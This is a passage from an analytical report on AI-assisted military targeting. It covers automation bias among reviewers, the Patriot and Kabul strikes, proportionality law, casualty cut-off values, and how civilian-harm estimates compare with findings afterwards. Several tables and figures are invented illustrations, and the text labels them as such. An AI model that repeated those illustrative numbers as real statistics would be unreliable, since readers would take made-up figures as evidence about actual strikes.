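Several people review most planned targets before a strike, which should catch more errors than a single review, but each may check less carefully because the others are also checking. The analyst may expect the lawyer to raise any problem, the lawyer may assume that the analyst has checked the building, and both may treat the software as another reviewer. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, counts accountability among the main ethical problems of decision support systems, especially military ones.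 A program cannot take responsibility for a decision, so if people leave part of the checking to it, nobody is accountable for that part.

In the example with 100 wrong targets, one careful reviewer who catches 80 percent lets 20 through. Three careless reviewers who each catch 20 percent let about 51 through (100 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), even if they work independently. If the second and third only check that the first has signed, 80 get through. Extra reviews also leave less time for each one, and if the same 20 people review every target three times, they have less than 5 minutes per review.

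A file with three signatures is weak evidence that three people examined the target. An investigator should ask what each signer opened and whether they could see earlier approvals before deciding.

### What students and cadets show about targeteers

The participants in these experiments were members of the public, students and cadets, not trained targeteers. Kahn and colleagues describe their study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. Holbrook and colleagues say their task does not resemble real military identification and call for tests on people with relevant expertise.

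The percentages therefore should not be applied to a targeting cell. Targeteers know their subject, can often ask for another image, and may be held responsible for mistakes, all of which should make them less likely to defer to the software. But they also work long shifts and use the same software for months, while the experimental sessions probably all lasted under two hours, except in the cadets' three-month exercise. Months of mostly correct results produce complacency, so the experiments could also understate the problem. Training alone is unlikely to remove it, since CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* found that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots.

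Differences between conditions in one experiment are more useful because they show which circumstances to look for. People deferred to the advice most when they could not recheck the evidence, and cadets relied more on advice they were told had been tested. All the advice experiments let participants answer before they saw the recommendation. But on many platforms, the label is already on the screen when the analyst first looks, so the analyst may never form an independent opinion.

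### The Patriot shootdowns and the Kabul strike

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, the Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria for this classification were too broad. The Tornado's identification signal was not working, and the equipment linking the battery to the wider air defence network had not yet arrived, so the Patriot crew could not easily check their screen against other units' data.

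The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The Ministry of Defence found that they had trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if they had waited. Ten days later, another Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had mistaken for a ballistic missile.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in a 2005 review of the Patriot's performance that its operation had been largely automatic and that operators had been trained to trust the software. It also noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots had engaged nine ballistic missiles. When flights outnumber missiles by that much, even a very low error rate can make many of the alarms false. If the system had mislabelled one flight in 10,000 as a missile, a hypothetical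 rate, it would have raised about four false alarms in addition to the nine for real missiles, so nearly a third of its alarms would have been false.

The Kabul strike involved no such alarm. On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bombing at the airport, US forces were looking for a white Toyota Corolla that they believed an Islamic State cell would use in another attack. They followed one for about eight hours and then hit it with a missile in the courtyard of a home. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

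Lieutenant General Sami Said, the US Air Force's inspector general, investigated and presented his findings that November. He found no violation of the law of war, but blamed errors in execution, breakdowns in communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new information as support for what one already believes. A child was visible in the video about two minutes before the launch, though Said considered the child easy to miss for anyone not looking for one. His public findings describe people interpreting intelligence and video, and do not attribute the identification to software.

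| | Patriot and the Tornado, 2003 | Kabul, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the wrong label came from | A computer's classification of a flight path | People's interpretation of intelligence and video |
| Time available | About one minute | About eight hours of observation |
| What might have exposed it | A link to other radars, or a short wait | The driver's identity, or a search of the video for civilians |
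| What investigators blamed | Broad criteria, missing equipment, and training to trust the system, among other things | Errors in execution, confirmation bias and poor communication |

In Kabul, staff watched for eight hours without correcting the label, because most of what they saw fitted an aid worker's day as well as an attacker's. White Corollas are very common in the city. A driver who makes several stops and loads containers into the boot may be preparing an attack or delivering water. As in al-Jadida, further observations that fit both explanations did not make either more likely. More time would have helped only if someone had used it to look for something an attacker would not do.

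The Patriot crew had no time for this kind of review, and their training discouraged it, so it would be unfair to blame their mistake only on their own bias. Kahn and colleagues note that if standing procedures tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the cause lies with senior levels of the organisation. An investigator who finds that operators accepted a wrong label should therefore read the training manual before judging them.

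A fault in a program can also spread further than one person's mistake. The broad criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile could have misled any battery that used them. When a wrong classification by software leads to a strike, investigators should find out where else the same rule or model version was running. After a human error, such as a team's misreading of one car in Kabul, they should check the team's other strikes.

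### Whether people with good tools do better

People can make terrible mistakes without software, so it is unfair to compare a reviewer who has a tool with a perfect reviewer. Supporters of decision support can reasonably reply that the alternative is a tired analyst with no tool, and that Maven detected the shepherd in the drone video far faster than a person did.

Wood and Rebera accept that a human "in the loop" may be unable to step in because of automation bias or a lack of time or understanding. But they think good character, experience and trained practical judgement can offset many of the problems of opaque systems, because experienced people notice things that nobody can write into a program. In the workshop case, a targeteer who grew up above a family business might wonder whether somebody lives behind the showroom. Wood and Rebera also treat judgement as a finite resource, so a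 commander who relies on it as a safeguard has to make sure that a reviewer with 50 files still has enough left for the last one.

They regard such qualities as impossible to quantify, but an overseer can count how many wrong targets people with these qualities catch. A useful test would give the same files, with known answers, to working targeteers without the tool, to targeteers with it, and to the tool alone. Everyone would have the same time per file. The people without the tool would also need to have never used it, because people can keep a tool's bias after they stop using it. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports three experiments in which people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away.

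The results would have to show wrong targets approved and correct ones rejected, since a team that rejects everything approves no mistakes. They should also separate the files on which the tool was right from those on which it was wrong. Suppose a tool that warns of doubtful targets flags 80 of the 100 wrong ones (again, invented figures):

| | Caught among the 80 flagged | Caught among the 20 not flagged | Wrong targets approved |
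|---|---|---|---|
| Targeteers without the tool | 48 | 12 | 40 |
| Targeteers with the tool | 76 | 4 | 20 |
| Tool alone, rejecting everything it flags | 80 | 0 | 20 |

The tool halves the number of wrong targets that get through, so the supporters' reply would be right on average. But targeteers who use it catch only 4 of the 20 mistakes it misses, and they would have caught 12 without it. They also do no better on wrong targets than the tool alone, so any contribution they make would have to come from approving correct targets that the tool flagged by mistake.

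The 20 unflagged files are likely to have something in common, such as a database entry that was wrong when the tool read it. If the test had included the school in Minab, its file might well have been among them. A commander could then learn little from an average improvement about the risk of repeating that strike.

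## Weighing the estimate and deciding whether to strike

After the reviews, a commander sees a target, a proposed weapon and an estimate, such as the two casualties in the house beside the workshop. The law of war governs how the commander may use that estimate.

### The rules behind the estimate

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States signed but never ratified it, and Israel has neither signed nor ratified it, but both accept its basic rules on attacks as binding custom.

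- **Distinction.** Armed forces may attack only fighters and military objectives. An object such as a building is a military objective if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and its destruction would bring a definite advantage in the circumstances at the time. If there is doubt about a place that civilians normally use, attackers must presume that it is civilian.
- **Precautions.** Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, and must choose weapons, methods and timing that avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians. They must call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian.
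- **Proportionality.** Attackers may not launch an attack if they expect it to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage that would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".

These are separate tests, and a strike has to pass all of them. Suppose the family in the house by the workshop leaves for the market at seven every morning and the rockets will still be there at eight. A strike at night might cause only two casualties, which a commander might not consider excessive. It would still break the rule on precautions, because waiting a few hours would spare the family without losing the target. A reviewer should therefore ask which alternatives the staff considered, and why they rejected them, before looking at the estimate. *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026), a Lieber Institute article by two law professors, argues that states now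 often reverse this order, accepting some civilian harm as proportionate and skipping the slower work of precautions.

The casualty estimate also covers only part of the harm that counts in a proportionality judgment. If a strike would wreck the town's only water pump with nobody nearby, the level 5 total would be zero, but the commander would still have to weigh the loss of the pump.

### The reasonable commander

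Courts judge the decision by what the commander could have expected beforehand, not by how many people died. A strike can be lawful even if it kills a hundred people whose presence nobody could have foreseen, and unlawful even if it kills no one because the residents happened to be out.

The usual standard is a *reasonable commander*, an imagined officer with proper training and the same information. In the 2003 case against Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose troops besieged Sarajevo, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

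"Reasonable use" means a commander can't escape blame by failing to look. Isler, the general who investigated the al-Jadida strike in Mosul, concluded that Brigadier General John Richardson would not have approved it if he had known civilians were inside. But according to Defense Daily, bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the house for the previous two days, and documents conflict on whether there was a high risk of civilian casualties. To judge whether the approval was reasonable, an investigator would need to know whether anyone told Richardson about the missing video.

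Better tools can raise the standard a commander must meet. If a platform holds an aid worker's report that 80 people are sleeping in a school, that report is available information, and a commander whose staff never searched for it is in a weaker position than one who had no such platform.

Fast operations can have the opposite effect. Opinio Juris warns that if a very high tempo becomes normal, people may start to judge which precautions are "feasible" and which mistakes are "reasonable" by that tempo. Human Rights Watch (2026) argues that armed forces cannot excuse a failure to take precautions by citing a time shortage they deliberately created. This seems right, and an overseer can check whether a force set its own deadline. A headquarters that planned a thousand strikes for the first day usually did, unlike troops under fire.

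### Why an estimate cannot settle proportionality

Casualties are estimated as a number of people, but military advantage has no unit of measurement. Suppose a strike on the workshop would probably injure or kill two people. With the same estimate, the commander might approve the strike if the group was about to fire the rockets at a crowded town, and refuse if the building held only rusted launchers.

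Staff could invent a unit, for example by scoring targets from 0 to 10 and allowing one expected casualty for every three points. This would only move the judgement to whoever set the scale. In 2000, a committee reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the tribunal's prosecutor. It thought a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would probably value military advantage and civilian harm differently. It proposed relying on the judgement of the "reasonable military commander", and expected such commanders to agree in many cases even if they disagreed about close ones.

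The military advantage is also uncertain. In the earlier example, a single report of crates left only a 31 percent chance that the workshop was a weapons store. The strike endangers the house equally whether or not the workshop holds rockets, but it achieves something only if the rockets are there. A commander who is told to expect two casualties, but not that the workshop is probably something other than a weapons store, has a misleading picture of the trade-off. A probability that low should stop the strike anyway under the rule of distinction, before anyone weighs proportionality.

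In their 2015 instruction, the Joint Chiefs of Staff call the estimate one input among many, along with the commander's objectives and the risk to friendly troops. They also require staff to tell the commander, on the graphic or aloud, how good the supporting information is and what assumptions, errors and uncertainties there are in the techniques used to reduce harm. But a level 5 worksheet gives a single total for each time of day, with no upper or lower limit, so the commander learns of the uncertainty only if someone adds it.

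### The casualty cut-off value

Under the 2015 instruction, the *casualty cut-off value* determined who had to approve a strike. The defence secretary or the president could set the value for an operation, and if neither did, the regional commander could. If the casualty estimate exceeded the value, the analyst recorded "CDE 5 High". The command then had to send the target to the defence secretary or the president for review, unless the rules of engagement had delegated that power.

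An estimate at or below the value counted as "CDE 5 Low", so "low" did not necessarily mean few casualties. If the value was 30, an estimate of 30 deaths and injuries counted as low.

The cut-off did not determine whether a strike was lawful. If it was 10, a strike on one parked motorcycle that was expected to cause 9 casualties would pass, although it would almost certainly be disproportionate. A strike expected to cause 12 casualties to stop a rocket attack on a full stadium would go to a higher authority, who could lawfully approve it. The Joint Chiefs state that the method does not change anyone's obligations under the law of war.

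Peter Gersten, a retired US Air Force officer who helped run the air campaign against Islamic State, told Defense Daily how the idea began. On 7 October 2001, the first day of the war in Afghanistan, the crew of an armed drone found the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar, getting into a car in Kandahar. A military lawyer at US Central Command saw four other people and refused to clear the shot because nobody could prove they were not civilians. Gersten's team, which had watched Omar for three days, believed they were bodyguards. Omar drove away, and the team lost him.

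A few months later, Gersten said, Central Command held a conference to agree on limits in advance, so that a general with a limit of six could approve a strike that endangered four people without a long argument. He said this was meant to help commanders overcome objections. The disagreement in Kandahar, however, was about distinction, and a limit of six would have allowed the strike without anyone settling whether the four people were civilians.

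The limit in the 2003 invasion of Iraq was 30, and by 2011 the military was using the term "non-combatant cut-off value". In the campaign against Islamic State, the value varied with the target. Gersten said it was 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander. A limit of zero did not always prevent civilian deaths. BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* says an official report found that a strike at Hatra in Iraq had violated the zero limit. By then, the coalition had admitted harming civilians only twice in 15 months of bombing. The cut-off applies to the estimate, so a strike can meet it and still kill people the staff did not know about.

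Gersten also said that when he needed a higher limit, he sometimes woke General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, to ask for a limit of 15, and that Austin told him every time to do what he thought best. If that recollection is accurate, Gersten may have asked only when he had a strong case, or the higher review may have been a formality. An overseer could tell which by checking how often superiors refused requests from several commanders or sent them back for changes.

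The Pentagon stopped using cut-off values in 2018. A spokesman told Defense Daily, "we did not find them to be either effective or useful". The edition of the instruction that removed them is not public, so outsiders can't tell which strikes now go to a higher authority.

Some people outside the Pentagon regretted the change. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, a former adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said the value forced a conversation about how much civilian harm was acceptable. Chris Woods of the monitoring group Airwars said there was strong evidence that civilians fared better when the value was lower. His claim is plausible but hard to confirm, because the United States relaxed its rules in late 2016, around the time the fighting moved into the crowded streets of Mosul, where more civilians would probably have died under any value.

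David Deptula, the retired US general quoted earlier, told Defense Daily that the zero limit was far stricter than international law requires and that it prolonged the campaign, giving Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. His argument depends on how many strikes the limit prevented, and he gives no figure. The number may have been small if commanders could get a higher limit with one phone call.

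### An estimate of nine and a limit of ten

An invented case shows how a cut-off can mislead. The cut-off is 10 casualties, and staff plan to strike a target beside a guesthouse with 3,000 square feet of floor in the hazard area. The density table gives 3 people per 1,000 square feet and the casualty factor is 1.0, so the estimate is 9 casualties. Because this is below the cut-off, the analyst records "CDE 5 Low", and the local commander may approve the strike.

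People have moved around the town since anyone compiled the table, so the analyst considers three possibilities for the guesthouse:

| Who is in the guesthouse | People per 1,000 square feet | Casualty estimate | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most guests have left | 1 | 3 | 30% |
| About as many as the table assumes | 3 | 9 | 40% |
| Displaced families have moved in | 10 | 30 | 30% |

Nine is the most likely result, but the average is 13.5 (0.3 × 3 + 0.4 × 9 + 0.3 × 30), which is over the limit. The average is higher because an estimate of 9 can be too high by at most 9 casualties but too low by far more. Over 100 such strikes, the files would record a total of 900 expected casualties, while the staff's probabilities give 1,350.

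Suppose another strike has an estimate of 12 and a range of only 11 to 13, because someone recently counted the residents. This strike goes to a higher authority and the guesthouse strike does not, although the guesthouse strike would cause more casualties on average and could cause 30.

Comparing the average with the cut-off would solve the problem in this example, but staff rarely have probabilities they can defend. It is easier to ask them for a low and a high estimate and refer the strike to a senior officer if the high one exceeds the cut-off. Senior officers would then review more strikes and might start approving them automatically. A wide range is also a reason to gather more information. If one visit by a local source could show whether displaced families are living in the guesthouse, the visit is a feasible precaution, and the estimate of 9 does not justify skipping it.

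A cut-off can also influence the estimates. An overseer could check for this by counting how many past estimates fell just below it and how many just above. If a unit with a cut-off of 10 has forty estimates of 9 or 10 and only three of 11 or 12, the staff have probably been adjusting something. They may have picked a smaller weapon or a safer hour, which the cut-off should encourage. They may also have entered a lower population density. Comparing the first and last versions of each worksheet would show what they changed.

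### The thresholds reported in Gaza

Israeli intelligence officers said in the +972 Magazine article on Lavender that early in the war the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior Hamas member it struck, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) quotes one of the officers as saying that 20 was permissible "even without special permission". The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order from the first day of the war let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that endangered up to 20 civilians.

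The Israeli military answered the +972 account in a statement to The Guardian in April 2024. It said that its procedures require it to assess the expected advantage and harm for each target individually, that it does not make these assessments by category, and that it does not strike when the expected harm is excessive. It also said that commanders assess proportionality on the information they have before a strike, not on its results.

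The military's last point is legally correct. On the main question, officers can have permission to strike up to a numerical limit and still be required to assess each strike individually. As with Lavender's list of names, the share of proposals that officers refused would show whether they followed that rule. If they approved nearly every proposal under the limit, they were applying the limit instead of assessing each strike.

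If the estimates were too low, the reported limits would also have allowed far more harm than they appeared to. In the earlier example of the phone-based method, the software counted 10 people in a building that still held 40. With the same fourfold undercount, a limit of 20 would permit strikes on buildings with 80 people inside.

### Whether numbers crowd out judgement

In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, legal scholars Dorsey and Bo (2025) reject the common view that decision-support tools merely assist. Using reports about Israeli systems, they argue that software now takes part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, and can limit or even exclude meaningful human involvement in decisions with legal consequences.

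In her own paper, Dorsey explains how this could affect proportionality, which requires commanders to weigh things that have no common measure. A number lets them avoid this difficulty. She sees the cut-off value as an early example, because it turned a judgement about a particular strike into a comparison of two figures. AI tools could extend this by producing the figures faster and for more strikes. She also describes *anchoring*, in which the first number a person sees pulls later judgements towards it. If the estimate is 9 and a drone crew then reports extra children in the yard, the commander may raise it to about 11 when the report should have led to a new count. Over time, she argues, commanders who often follow the software's recommendations may lose the skill of weighing such cases themselves.

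The opposing view is that commanders with poor information kill people by mistake, and better data would help them take precautions. According to Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI*, supporters of these tools expect more accurate operations, fewer human errors and less harm to civilians. Michael Schmitt, a law professor and former US Air Force lawyer, similarly argued in a 2013 reply to Human Rights Watch that banning autonomous weapons in advance would rule out uses that might harm civilians less than existing weapons do. His argument should apply more easily to decision support, where a person still decides.

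The argument also has a legal basis. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target, so a unit with a tool that could find the family in the guesthouse would need a good reason not to use it. But this duty does not require anyone to trust a result of "no civilians found".

The two sides agree more than their titles suggest. Dorsey accepts that such tools can sometimes help prevent violations, and cites work by the CNA researcher Larry Lewis and a colleague on using AI to reduce civilian harm. Lewis told Defense Daily that the Pentagon needs statistics on how well its estimation tools work, because predicted and actual harm differ.

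The al-Jadida strike supports the second view, because by Isler's account a true count of the people inside would have stopped it. The reported practice in Gaza supports Dorsey's view, because officers described a number that made strikes easier to approve. Which effect dominates probably depends on what a unit does with the estimates. An overseer could check how often staff changed, delayed or dropped a strike after seeing an estimate. If a tool has produced 500 estimates and staff altered only five strikes, it is mostly helping them approve plans they already had. So few changes would be less worrying if nearly all the targets were in open country.

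### Who answers for a wrong output

Software has no legal duties, so responsibility for an unlawful strike falls on people and states. The rules on precautions bind those who plan or decide on an attack, who can include staff officers as well as the commander who approves it. A state is responsible for violations by its armed forces, whether the mistake came from a person or a program.

Criminal responsibility is narrower, because under the statute of the International Criminal Court a disproportionate attack is a war crime only if the person launched it intentionally, knowing that the harm to civilians would be clearly excessive. A commander who honestly believed a wrong output therefore has a strong defence against that charge. The Lieber Institute article says that relying on AI does not absolve commanders, and that civilian harm from such mistakes could amount to war crimes, particularly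 if the use of the system was reckless. A commander who kept approving strikes after learning that a detector was wrong half the time would be in much greater legal difficulty than one whose staff had reported a good test result.

This leaves a gap in responsibility where everyone relied on someone else. The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the problem the "responsibility gap" in 2004, writing about learning machines whose behaviour neither makers nor users can fully predict. Opinio Juris describes a related problem in decision support. Information passes through so many systems that investigators struggle to establish who knew what, and more of the resulting harm can then pass as a reasonable mistake. Opinio Juris argues that this makes responsibility harder to assign but does not remove it.

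The gap also existed before AI. After the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the same committee that had proposed the "reasonable military commander" concluded that the aircrew was not responsible for being given the wrong target, and that prosecuting senior leaders would be inappropriate because another agency had supplied the wrong information. Nobody stood trial, but the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others, and the US government paid $4.5 million to the victims' families and $28 million for the damaged embassy.

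The Minab case raises the same question of whose knowledge counts. A former target analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency said in a Sky documentary that internal rules required staff to revalidate developed targets every three to five years. He said analysts had repeatedly warned their superiors that the records were years out of date, and that the agency's leaders considered the level of upkeep acceptable. Opinio Juris says that relying on records known to be outdated is arguably reckless disregard for civilians rather than an accident, and that commanders should have known of the risk at Minab.

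The first claim is stronger than the second. If the analyst is right, the agency's leaders knew that the database was unreliable, which counts heavily against the United States as a state. But his account is one person's testimony, and it does not show that the warnings reached whoever approved the strike. An investigator would have to establish whether anyone at Central Command had heard that the Iranian records were out of date and, if so, what they did about it. If they knew and did not order fresh checks of targets near homes or schools, they could hardly claim to have relied on the database in good faith. If nobody told them, the officials who accepted the poor upkeep are the more obvious people to question, although they never approved a strike.

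## Checking estimates against results after a strike

If the commander approves the strike on the workshop with an estimate of two casualties in the nearest house, someone has to check afterwards to find out whether the estimate was right. US doctrine calls this work *combat assessment* and divides it into four parts.

*Battle damage assessment* examines a strike's effect on its target. Analysts first judge the physical damage, often from a picture taken soon after the strike. They then judge whether the target can still function, and later how its loss affects the enemy's wider system. Physical damage can be misleading, since a workshop with a hole in its roof may still hold usable rockets, and a flattened one may have been empty.

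*Collateral damage assessment* covers everything else the weapon damaged. For the workshop, the analyst would look first at the house 30 metres away and then at the houses and clinic beyond it.

*Munitions effectiveness assessment* examines how the weapon performed, including whether it landed where the crew aimed it and detonated as planned. A reviewer needs this information to explain a wrong estimate. If a bomb landed 20 metres east of the aimpoint and wrecked a house that was expected to survive, the error may be in the delivery and not in the table of weapon effects.

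Finally, the staff recommend whether to strike again. A second strike needs a new estimate, because the first may have brought neighbours and rescuers to the site.

Reports of dead or injured civilians usually go through a separate civilian harm assessment, which can start from a crew's account, a journalist's question or a relative's complaint. The Department of Defense counts only cases in which it concludes that civilian casualties are "more likely than not". If assessors thought there was a 40 percent chance of civilian deaths in each of ten strikes, about four of them would probably have killed civilians, but the official count would be zero.

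The findings can also take years. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War (2026), updated its findings for 2018 in its report on operations in 2025. A strike with no known civilian deaths may therefore later be found to have caused some.

The Joint Chiefs issued an instruction on reducing and responding to civilian harm in July 2024, but the staff for this work then shrank. The Pentagon's civilian protection programme fell from just under 200 people to about two dozen by the start of the war on Iran, according to officials who spoke to Defense One (2026). Central Command had said it needed at least nine of its 16 staff to function. The Intercept (2026) reports that the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence had 40 staff at the start of 2025 and expected to be fully operational by the end of that year, but never was. The Department of War (2026) acknowledged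 in the centre's annual report that staff and funding were still reduced when the fiscal year ended.

### What an image taken afterwards can show

Software can do part of the damage assessment by comparing images from before and after a strike and grading the damage to each building. In 2019 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit ran a public competition, xView2, to develop such programs. Its data set had before-and-after satellite images of about 850,000 buildings in areas hit by natural disasters, each graded on a four-level scale from "no damage" to "destroyed".

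A program like this can check a whole town in the time an analyst needs for a few streets. It may also find unexpected damage, perhaps to a house well outside the hazard area, and so show investigators where to go.

Damage assessment software can only grade what the camera captures. A bomb can go through the roof and explode on the ground floor, leaving a small hole and four standing walls. Software trained on storm damage, such as torn-off roofs, might grade that building as slightly damaged even if everyone on the ground floor died. A collapsed building can also be misgraded, because a slab that comes down in one piece looks much like an intact roof from above.

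Overhead images do not show people under the rubble, so an analyst comparing them could not have counted the 101 people who died in the house in al-Jadida. Video helps if the aircraft stays long enough to record neighbours carrying out bodies, but it has often left for another task by then. When software detects no bodies after a strike on a building, the result is therefore almost no evidence of how many people died.

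Overhead cameras are more likely to miss deaths inside buildings than deaths in the open, which biases the records. In a hypothetical example, 20 strikes each kill civilians, 10 in the open and 10 inside buildings, but cameras reveal deaths in 9 of the open-air strikes and only 1 of the others. In the records, strikes in the open would appear to kill civilians nine times as often, although the real rates were equal. A commander who relied on those records might prefer to strike people indoors, mistakenly believing that this put fewer civilians at risk.

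During the campaign against Islamic State, US forces relied mainly on satellites, drones and surveillance flights to establish whether civilians had died, a Pentagon spokesman said, according to PBS. He acknowledged that they could not be sure every person killed was a combatant. Just Security points out that the Pentagon's assessments in Syria did not include visits to the sites or interviews with survivors, who could have identified the people in a building when it collapsed.

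### Comparing predictions with findings

To check casualty estimates, a reviewer groups past strikes by the number of civilian casualties the staff predicted and compares each group with what investigators found. Suppose the staff predicted zero casualties for each of 200 strikes, and investigators find that 10 of them killed civilians. The estimate was wrong in at least 5 percent of these strikes.

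The true figure could be much higher, because the other 190 strikes include any where civilians died and nobody found out. A reviewer can estimate how many by sending investigators to ask at a random sample of the 190 sites. If they visit 38 sites, one in five, and find civilian deaths at 4 of them, there were probably about 20 such strikes among the 190. The total would then be about 30 of the 200, or 15 percent. The sample has to be random because investigators who went only where relatives had complained would overstate the rate, and those who went only where the roads were safe might understate it.

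The other groups need the same comparison. All the figures in this invented table combine deaths and injuries, as the level 5 worksheet does, because comparing the worksheet's total with a count of deaths alone would make the estimates look too high.

| Predicted casualties per strike | Strikes | Total predicted | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 0 | 34 |
| 1 to 5 | 50 | 120 | 60 |
| 6 to 15 | 10 | 90 | 110 |
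| All | 260 | 210 | 204 |

The estimated casualty total nearly matches the total found, but the estimates are not close for any group. They were too low in the top and bottom groups. In the middle group they appear to be double the true number, though investigators may have missed half the casualties. The casualties found can prove that an estimate was too low, but proving that one was too high also requires showing that investigators would have found any additional casualties.

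A command can only check estimates for strikes that it carried out. Suppose estimates are as often too high as too low. High estimates tend to push a strike over the limit, where a senior officer may refuse it, while low ones let it through. The strikes that go ahead will therefore include a larger share of underestimates than the method produces overall. Reviewers should expect this even with a good method, and commanders have reason to treat an estimate just under a limit with some suspicion.

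After finding the strikes that went wrong, the reviewer should sort them by cause, because a command can't work out what to fix from an overall error rate. If the crew ignored a restriction, the estimate did not describe the strike that took place. A better population density table would have helped if 80 people were sleeping in a block listed with 20, but not if the staff had identified the wrong building.

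### No published test of the estimation tools

The Pentagon has not published a comparison of its estimates with the results of strikes. A 2018 study by Larry Lewis and a colleague, cited by Defense Daily, found that the formal process "has never been calibrated with real world data". According to the study, calibration could help correct both underestimates and overestimates. Where the method overestimates harm, commanders are turning down strikes they could safely approve, so armed forces have their own reasons to want the comparison.

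As of January 2021, the Pentagon had also released nothing on how well the DCiDE software helps to reduce casualties. When Defense Daily asked about it, Lewis said "we don't really have an answer". He blamed a lack of money and the absence of anyone in the department whose job was to push for the work. He also said that the defence secretary had approved a 2018 review of civilian casualties, but that very little had resulted from it.

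There are arguments for doing without such statistics. The live tests behind the software measure a weapon under more controlled conditions than visits to bombed sites can. Central Command also stresses that the method depends on trained analysts, so a bad result may come from an analyst's input rather than the software.

The first argument covers only the physics. Tests on a range can measure how far fragments fly but not how many people sleep in a house in Mosul, and the worst errors arise in estimating occupancy. The second argument is a good reason to test analysts and software together. Lewis said there was a systematic problem with strikes on structures, which caused casualties not anticipated in the approval process. If he is right, the errors follow a pattern, and staff could correct for at least some of them.

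### What reporters found at the strike sites

The closest thing to a public validation comes from journalists. Between April 2016 and June 2017, Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of nearly 150 airstrikes in northern Iraq for The New York Times Magazine. They interviewed survivors, collected bomb fragments, and gave the coalition the coordinates of 103 strikes in three areas, asking which were its own. One in five of the coalition strikes they identified had killed civilians. The coalition reported civilian deaths in 89 of its more than 14,000 strikes in Iraq, or about one in 157.

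The 31-fold gap may overstate how far the coalition undercounted deadly strikes. The reporters worked in areas where Islamic State had held towns and villages, so strikes there may have been more dangerous than average, and they did not know what the staff had predicted for each one. But they looked for every strike in the places they studied, including those that nobody had reported to the coalition. Even if their areas were five times as dangerous as the rest of Iraq, the official rate would still be about six times too low.

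The New York Times' second investigation, *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (2021), drew on the military's confidential assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties. According to ANI (2021), it concluded that the true toll was far above the official totals of 1,417 civilian deaths in Iraq and Syria and 188 in Afghanistan.

| | 2017 investigation | 2021 investigation |
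|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Every airstrike the reporters could find in three areas | Reports of harm that the military had already received |
| Size | 103 strikes in the detailed sample, nearly 150 sites visited | More than 1,300 assessments, with visits to more than 100 sites |
| What it can show | How often strikes killed civilians | Why they did, and how the military handled the reports |
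| What it misses | Strikes elsewhere | Strikes that nobody reported |

The 2021 files are better evidence about causes. In Ramadi, Iraq, in November 2015, American forces saw a man dragging an "unknown heavy object" into a fighting position and hit the building. The New York Times reported that the military's review found the object was a child. In another case, the military mistook a car for a bomb. The car was carrying Majid Mahmoud Ahmed, his wife and their two children, who were escaping the fighting. The strike killed all four and three other civilians.

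At the sites its reporters visited, the newspaper found that misidentification was a major factor in 17 percent of incidents, and that these incidents accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries. The Joint Chiefs had written in 2015 that most incidents began with misidentification. Both claims are uncertain, and they may use different definitions. If the newspaper's figure is right, most of the harm came to people near a correctly identified target, and estimates of that harm matter more than the Joint Chiefs' remark suggests.

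AFP's *Pentagon documents reveal 'deeply flawed' US air war* (2021) quotes the newspaper's report that no record included "a finding of wrongdoing or disciplinary action". In a critical published reply, Stephen Renner, who chairs the strategy department at the US Air War College, stressed that planners chose the smallest weapon that would do the job and that a lawyer and a senior officer reviewed each strike. Both accounts could be true, because a careful process can still go wrong at a steady rate, and people reviewing a single strike would have no way of noticing.

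### Somalia before and after Maven

On 1 April 2018 a US strike hit a vehicle near El Buur, in central Somalia. US Africa Command announced that the strike had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians. A year later the command admitted that the dead included a woman and a child, according to The Intercept (2019). The Intercept (2020) reported that in early 2020 the command still maintained that these were its only two civilian casualties in more than a decade of strikes and raids, while Airwars put the number of civilian deaths up to 6,800 percent higher, which would be nearly 140 people.

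In November 2026 Shabibi used Airwars' records to examine whether harm changed after Project Maven's detectors reached Baledogle, a Somali airbase used by US special forces. Katrina Manson's book dates their arrival to December 2017. The table gives the figures for the two years on either side of that date, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), which takes them from The Intercept's version of the analysis. Deaths per strike are calculated from those figures.

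| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

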